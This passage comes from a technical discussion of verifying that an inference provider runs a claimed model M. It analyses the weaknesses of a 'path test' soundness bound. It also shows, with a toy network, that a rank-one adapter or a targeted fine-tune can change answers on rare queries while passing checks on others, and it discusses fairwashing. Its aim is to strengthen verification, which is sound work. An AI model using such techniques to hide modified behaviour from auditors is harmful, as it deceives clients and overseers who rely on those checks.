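A server may also run one substitute on every query, but one whose answers differ from M's only occasionally. The soundness theorem for the path test seems to cover this case and in fact says very little about it. The definition that Anchuri and colleagues use limits the probability of a joint event, in which the output is far from M's and the test accepts. The client would rather know how often the test accepts when the output is far from M's:

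$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{far}] = \frac{\Pr[\text{far and accept}]}{\Pr[\text{far}]} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Pr[\text{far}]}.$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent and the substitute's outputs are far from M's on 1 per cent of queries. The test can then accept while the output is far from M's on at most 1 per cent of queries, so even a test that accepts everything would satisfy the bound.

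| Share of queries with far-off outputs | Most of those outputs that a test with a 2% bound may accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 2% or less | all of them |

If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, the joint bound has to be 0.05 per cent to guarantee that at most 5 per cent of the wrong answers get through. Measuring the test's error only on queries with far-off outputs would be more direct, but it takes a lot of data. Even if the test catches every wrong answer in a trial, the client needs 299 wrong answers to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the test misses less than 1 per cent of them. At one wrong answer per 100 queries, the client would have to run about 30,000 queries through both models.

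The path test can still do much better than the theorem suggests. Suppose somebody fine-tunes all of M's weights to produce an unwanted answer to one rare kind of question. Every query uses the changed weights, so there may be residuals throughout the trace even when the answer is the same as M's. A client could then detect the substitute from ordinary questions, which a test that reads only answers can't do.

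This advantage depends on the change affecting activations on ordinary queries. A rank-one adapter adds $u v^\top$ to a weight matrix, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors, so it changes the neurons' weighted sums by $u$ times the dot product of $v$ with the layer's input. If that dot product is zero for a query, the adapter has no effect on that query.

The toy network used to explain the path test can illustrate this. M computes $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $y = h_1+2h_2$. Let an adapter with $u = (1,2)$ and $v = (2,-1)$ act on the hidden layer. It adds $2x_1-x_2$ to the first sum and twice that to the second. On the query $(1,2)$, the addition is zero and the trace is exactly M's. On the query $(2,1)$, the results are different:

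| Neuron | M's true value | Claimed value | Recomputed with M's weights | Local residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| $y$ | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Every path now fails at a hidden neuron, so a client who tests this answer detects the substitute with certainty. Testing the answer to $(1,2)$ would reveal nothing, however many neurons the client checked, because that answer and its whole trace are correct. When a change does not affect the computation on most queries, the client should therefore test the answers it relies on rather than infer their quality from tests on other queries.

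### When a close answer is good enough

One defence of these tests is that a client may not care about the substitutes they miss. Anchuri and colleagues define a secure protocol in a way that reflects this, by allowing approximately correct outputs. If nobody can distinguish an 8-bit copy's answers from M's, the client has arguably received what it wanted, even if it paid too much. A photo classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.95 will usually be just as useful.

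The defence works when the client only wants the answer to this one query and the distance between outputs reflects how serious a mistake would be. The outputs must also be close on this query, not just on average. A substitute that matches M on 99 per cent of medical questions and gives dangerous advice on the rest has a small average distance from M, but it can still harm a patient who asks one of the remaining questions.

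Long texts complicate the choice of distance. Suppose the two models' probabilities for the next token always differ by a total variation distance of 0.01. Even if their random choices are matched as closely as possible, the models then pick different tokens 1 per cent of the time, so the chance that two answers of 500 tokens agree throughout is at most $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7 per cent. One different token can make a computer program or a calculation wrong, though it may not matter in a summary, where many wordings are equally good. A small distance at each token therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole answer is close in any sense the client cares about.

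Small differences can also matter when they are all in the same direction. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for customers. For example, a model might score loan applications from 0 to 100 and approve those with at least 60. A substitute that lowered one group's scores by 2 points would stay within a distance of 5 on every application. If 4 per cent of that group would have scored at least 60 but less than 62, the substitute would still reject all of those applicants.

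Some clients need M itself, even if a substitute would give identical answers. A researcher who publishes measurements of M needs results that come from M, and a company that promised to use only a model trained on licensed data breaks that promise if the substitute was trained on unlicensed data. For these clients, the distance between outputs is the wrong standard, and the tolerance on the residuals should be only as large as needed to allow for rounding error when the provider runs M.
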